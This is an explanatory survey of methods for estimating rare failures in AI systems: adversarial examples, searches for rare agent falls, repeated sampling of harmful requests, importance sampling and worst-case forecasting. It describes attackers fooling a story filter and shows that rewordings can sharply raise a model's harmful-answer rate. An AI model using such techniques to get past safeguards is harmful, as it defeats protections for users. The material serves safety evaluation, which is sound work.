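If errors stay at least a distance e from half of the noisy pictures, they can't be more common under the noise than the points beyond a flat boundary at that distance. This is because, among all sets of errors with the same probability under the noise, one with a flat boundary stays furthest from the typical noisy picture. Randomized smoothing gets its radius from the same geometry.

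The theorem also helps explain why a network can classify most heavily noisy pictures correctly and still be easy to attack. Ford and colleagues consider a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy pictures when s is 0.1, and its nearest error is only 0.23 from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away. An adversary can choose the direction of the change, so it needs a change less than a twentieth of that size.

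In their experiments, Ford and colleagues used a search to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The search may miss the nearest error and find one farther away, so using its distance in the formula can make the error rate look lower than it is. A verifier could guarantee the distances, but it would have to check the noisy pictures as well as the original.

Even with perfect distances, the limit applies only to pictures like those the noise produces. Fog changes the whole picture in a pattern that independent noise in each pixel would almost never produce. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than an ordinary one under noise and blur, but when contrast was severely reduced, it classified only 55.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. A request of a kind nobody tested differs even more from the noisy pictures, and it isn't clear what the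 equivalent of random noise would be for text.

### Finding rare falls

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied an adversary that can choose only among ordinary situations. They trained an agent to keep a simulated human body standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, longer than the training itself, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

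The team trained another network to predict which starting positions lead to falls. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so the predictor learned from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. Testing the positions it rated most likely to cause a fall found one after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated car, the search was 198 times faster.

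Estimating how often the agent falls was harder than finding a single fall, because it requires examples of every common kind of fall. Getting reliably within a factor of three of the true rate took 15,000 episodes with the predictor, compared with 510,000 with random testing. This 34-fold reduction is about a hundredth of the reduction for finding one fall.

The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways similar to the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the situations that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those situations but still fell from other positions.

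### A filter that became harder to fool

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on failures that attackers find also reduces failures in ordinary use. At Redwood Research, they built a filter for a program that continues stories. The filter had to reject any new sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote sentences that fooled the filter, and the team trained the filter on those sentences, then repeated the process with new kinds of attack.

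The average time attackers needed to fool the filter rose from 13 minutes to 26 with a tool that suggested wording changes, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

The team saw no difference between the filters on ordinary sentences. About 100,000 test sentences contained 2,447 injuries, of which the original filter missed two and the later versions missed two or three. The training could still have reduced the miss rate several-fold without the test detecting it, because two misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

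Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the filter's reliability to its strict threshold. It rejected any sentence whose score for injury was above about 0.2%, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers liked the resulting stories as much as unfiltered ones, because the generator could try another sentence. An over-cautious rule is a much bigger problem for a system that has to answer a particular question.

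Most of the weaknesses that attackers found in the final filter also existed in earlier versions. So the training had removed some failures and left others in place, while creating few new ones.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five fairly small models. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most likely word at every step. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer.

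| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of answers. But an evaluation with one answer per request would have given this model the same score as Qwen2.5-7B and missed most of the requests it can fail on.

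Another model judged the answers, and with 10,000 attempts per request, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if no answers were harmful. The rate must have been lower for Olmo-3-7B, where the judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests. That implies at most about one false alarm per 50,000 answers, but false alarms could be more frequent on other models' answers.

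### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and 10,000 is still far too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, which draws answers from an unsafe version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. Both are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive word. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate of the real model's failure probability is

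(1/k) × the sum of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over the k answers.

Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model and 1 in 5 under the unsafe version. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each counts for (1/10,000)/(1/5), or 0.0005, so they add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which matches the probability under the real model. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

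In tests, this method matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the direct counts used only 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were far below one in a million.

The method can also go wrong without any obvious sign. Suppose a second harmful answer also has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. The true failure probability is now 2 in 10,000. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss the second answer, so the estimate will be half the true value. In the rare sample that includes it, that one answer gets a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 20%. The estimates are right on average, but nearly every one is too low. Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. It resembles the weakness of red-teaming, because the estimate leaves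 out kinds of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces.

Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular words. For the rarest events, 95% of repeated runs typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the appearance of a word is much easier to define than harm.

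In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) applied related methods to models that developers had trained to avoid a particular failure. In their main example, a model writes code that compares two secret passwords. The comparison should always take the same time, because otherwise an attacker can learn about the secret from the delay. Neither the original model nor the retrained one typically makes this mistake in 2,000 attempts, so counting failures in that many attempts can't show whether the retraining helped. Comparing the models by counting failures took a few hundred thousand attempts. The new method needs about 1,000 labelled attempts, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

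Developers still mostly count failures directly. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a 2025 study that found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of more than 1,000 cases per million runs.

Importance sampling needs a second, less safe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It periodically shifts computation towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, based on the model's internal activity.

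### From one request to many

A user can greatly raise the estimated probability of a harmful answer just by rewording a request, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

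The total risk depends heavily on the few worst requests, which a small test will probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst request would be in a much larger set. They measured each test request's probability p of producing the behavior and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). In many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the larger set.

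For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10%. A small test can therefore indicate a risk of failure over more requests, even if the model never fails during the test.

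Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

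Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. Forecast errors were much lower in a smaller experiment with real sampled answers. No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, and that ordinary users may find new uses for it. The forecasts extend a straight line fitted to earlier requests, so they can't account for either change.

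Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas, using importance sampling for each request and then predicting the worst case among unseen ones. The predictions were accurate, but the unseen requests were picked at random from the same collection of rewordings, so most of them probably closely resembled requests used to make the prediction.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Researchers also disagree about which estimation method is best, partly because the answer depends on how they measure error. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million, and one method estimates zero while another estimates one in 100,000. By squared error, the estimate of zero is better, because it is off by 0.000001 and the other by 0.000009. But a developer who trusted the estimate of zero would conclude that the failure can't happen. If researchers instead measure error by the ratio between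 the estimate and the true probability, an estimate of zero has infinite error, and a single one makes a method's average error infinite.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines this problem on a benchmark from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next word. To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which developers don't have for real rare failures.

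They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When the two errors were penalized about equally, their method was usually the most accurate. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the older method.

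The benchmark's "true" probabilities are also estimates. They come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times, and its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical risk estimation, not "a formal safety-certification method".

### The next million uses

The results of these methods are easier to compare when they all refer to the next million uses of a system. The figures in the first two columns are examples:

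| Evidence | What it implies for the next million uses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that covers all but 1 in 10,000 inputs | At most 100 failures on average | The proof's assumptions hold, and new inputs fall outside it no more often than before |
| 10,000 random tests without a failure | Fewer than about 300 failures on average, with 95% confidence | The tests resemble real use |
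| A search that found no failure | No limit | – |
| An importance-sampling estimate of 1 in 100,000, correct to within a factor of three | About 3 to 30 failures on average | The unsafe version produces every important kind of failure, and users send the same requests |
| A forecast from the most dangerous test requests | A rough failure probability for the worst request | The trend continues, and new requests come from the same source |

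A proof and a set of tests can show more together than either could alone. Suppose a proof covers all but 1 in 10,000 inputs, and a program can recognise which inputs are covered. The developers run that program on 3 million logged inputs and find about 300 that the proof doesn't cover. They test the system on those 300 and see no failures. By the 3/n rule, the system fails on less than 1% of uncovered inputs, so its overall failure rate is below 1% of 1 in 10,000, or one in a million. Without the proof, the developers would have had to judge the system's answers to all 3 million inputs to show this.

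This calculation works only for ordinary use, because an adversary can send nothing but uncovered inputs.
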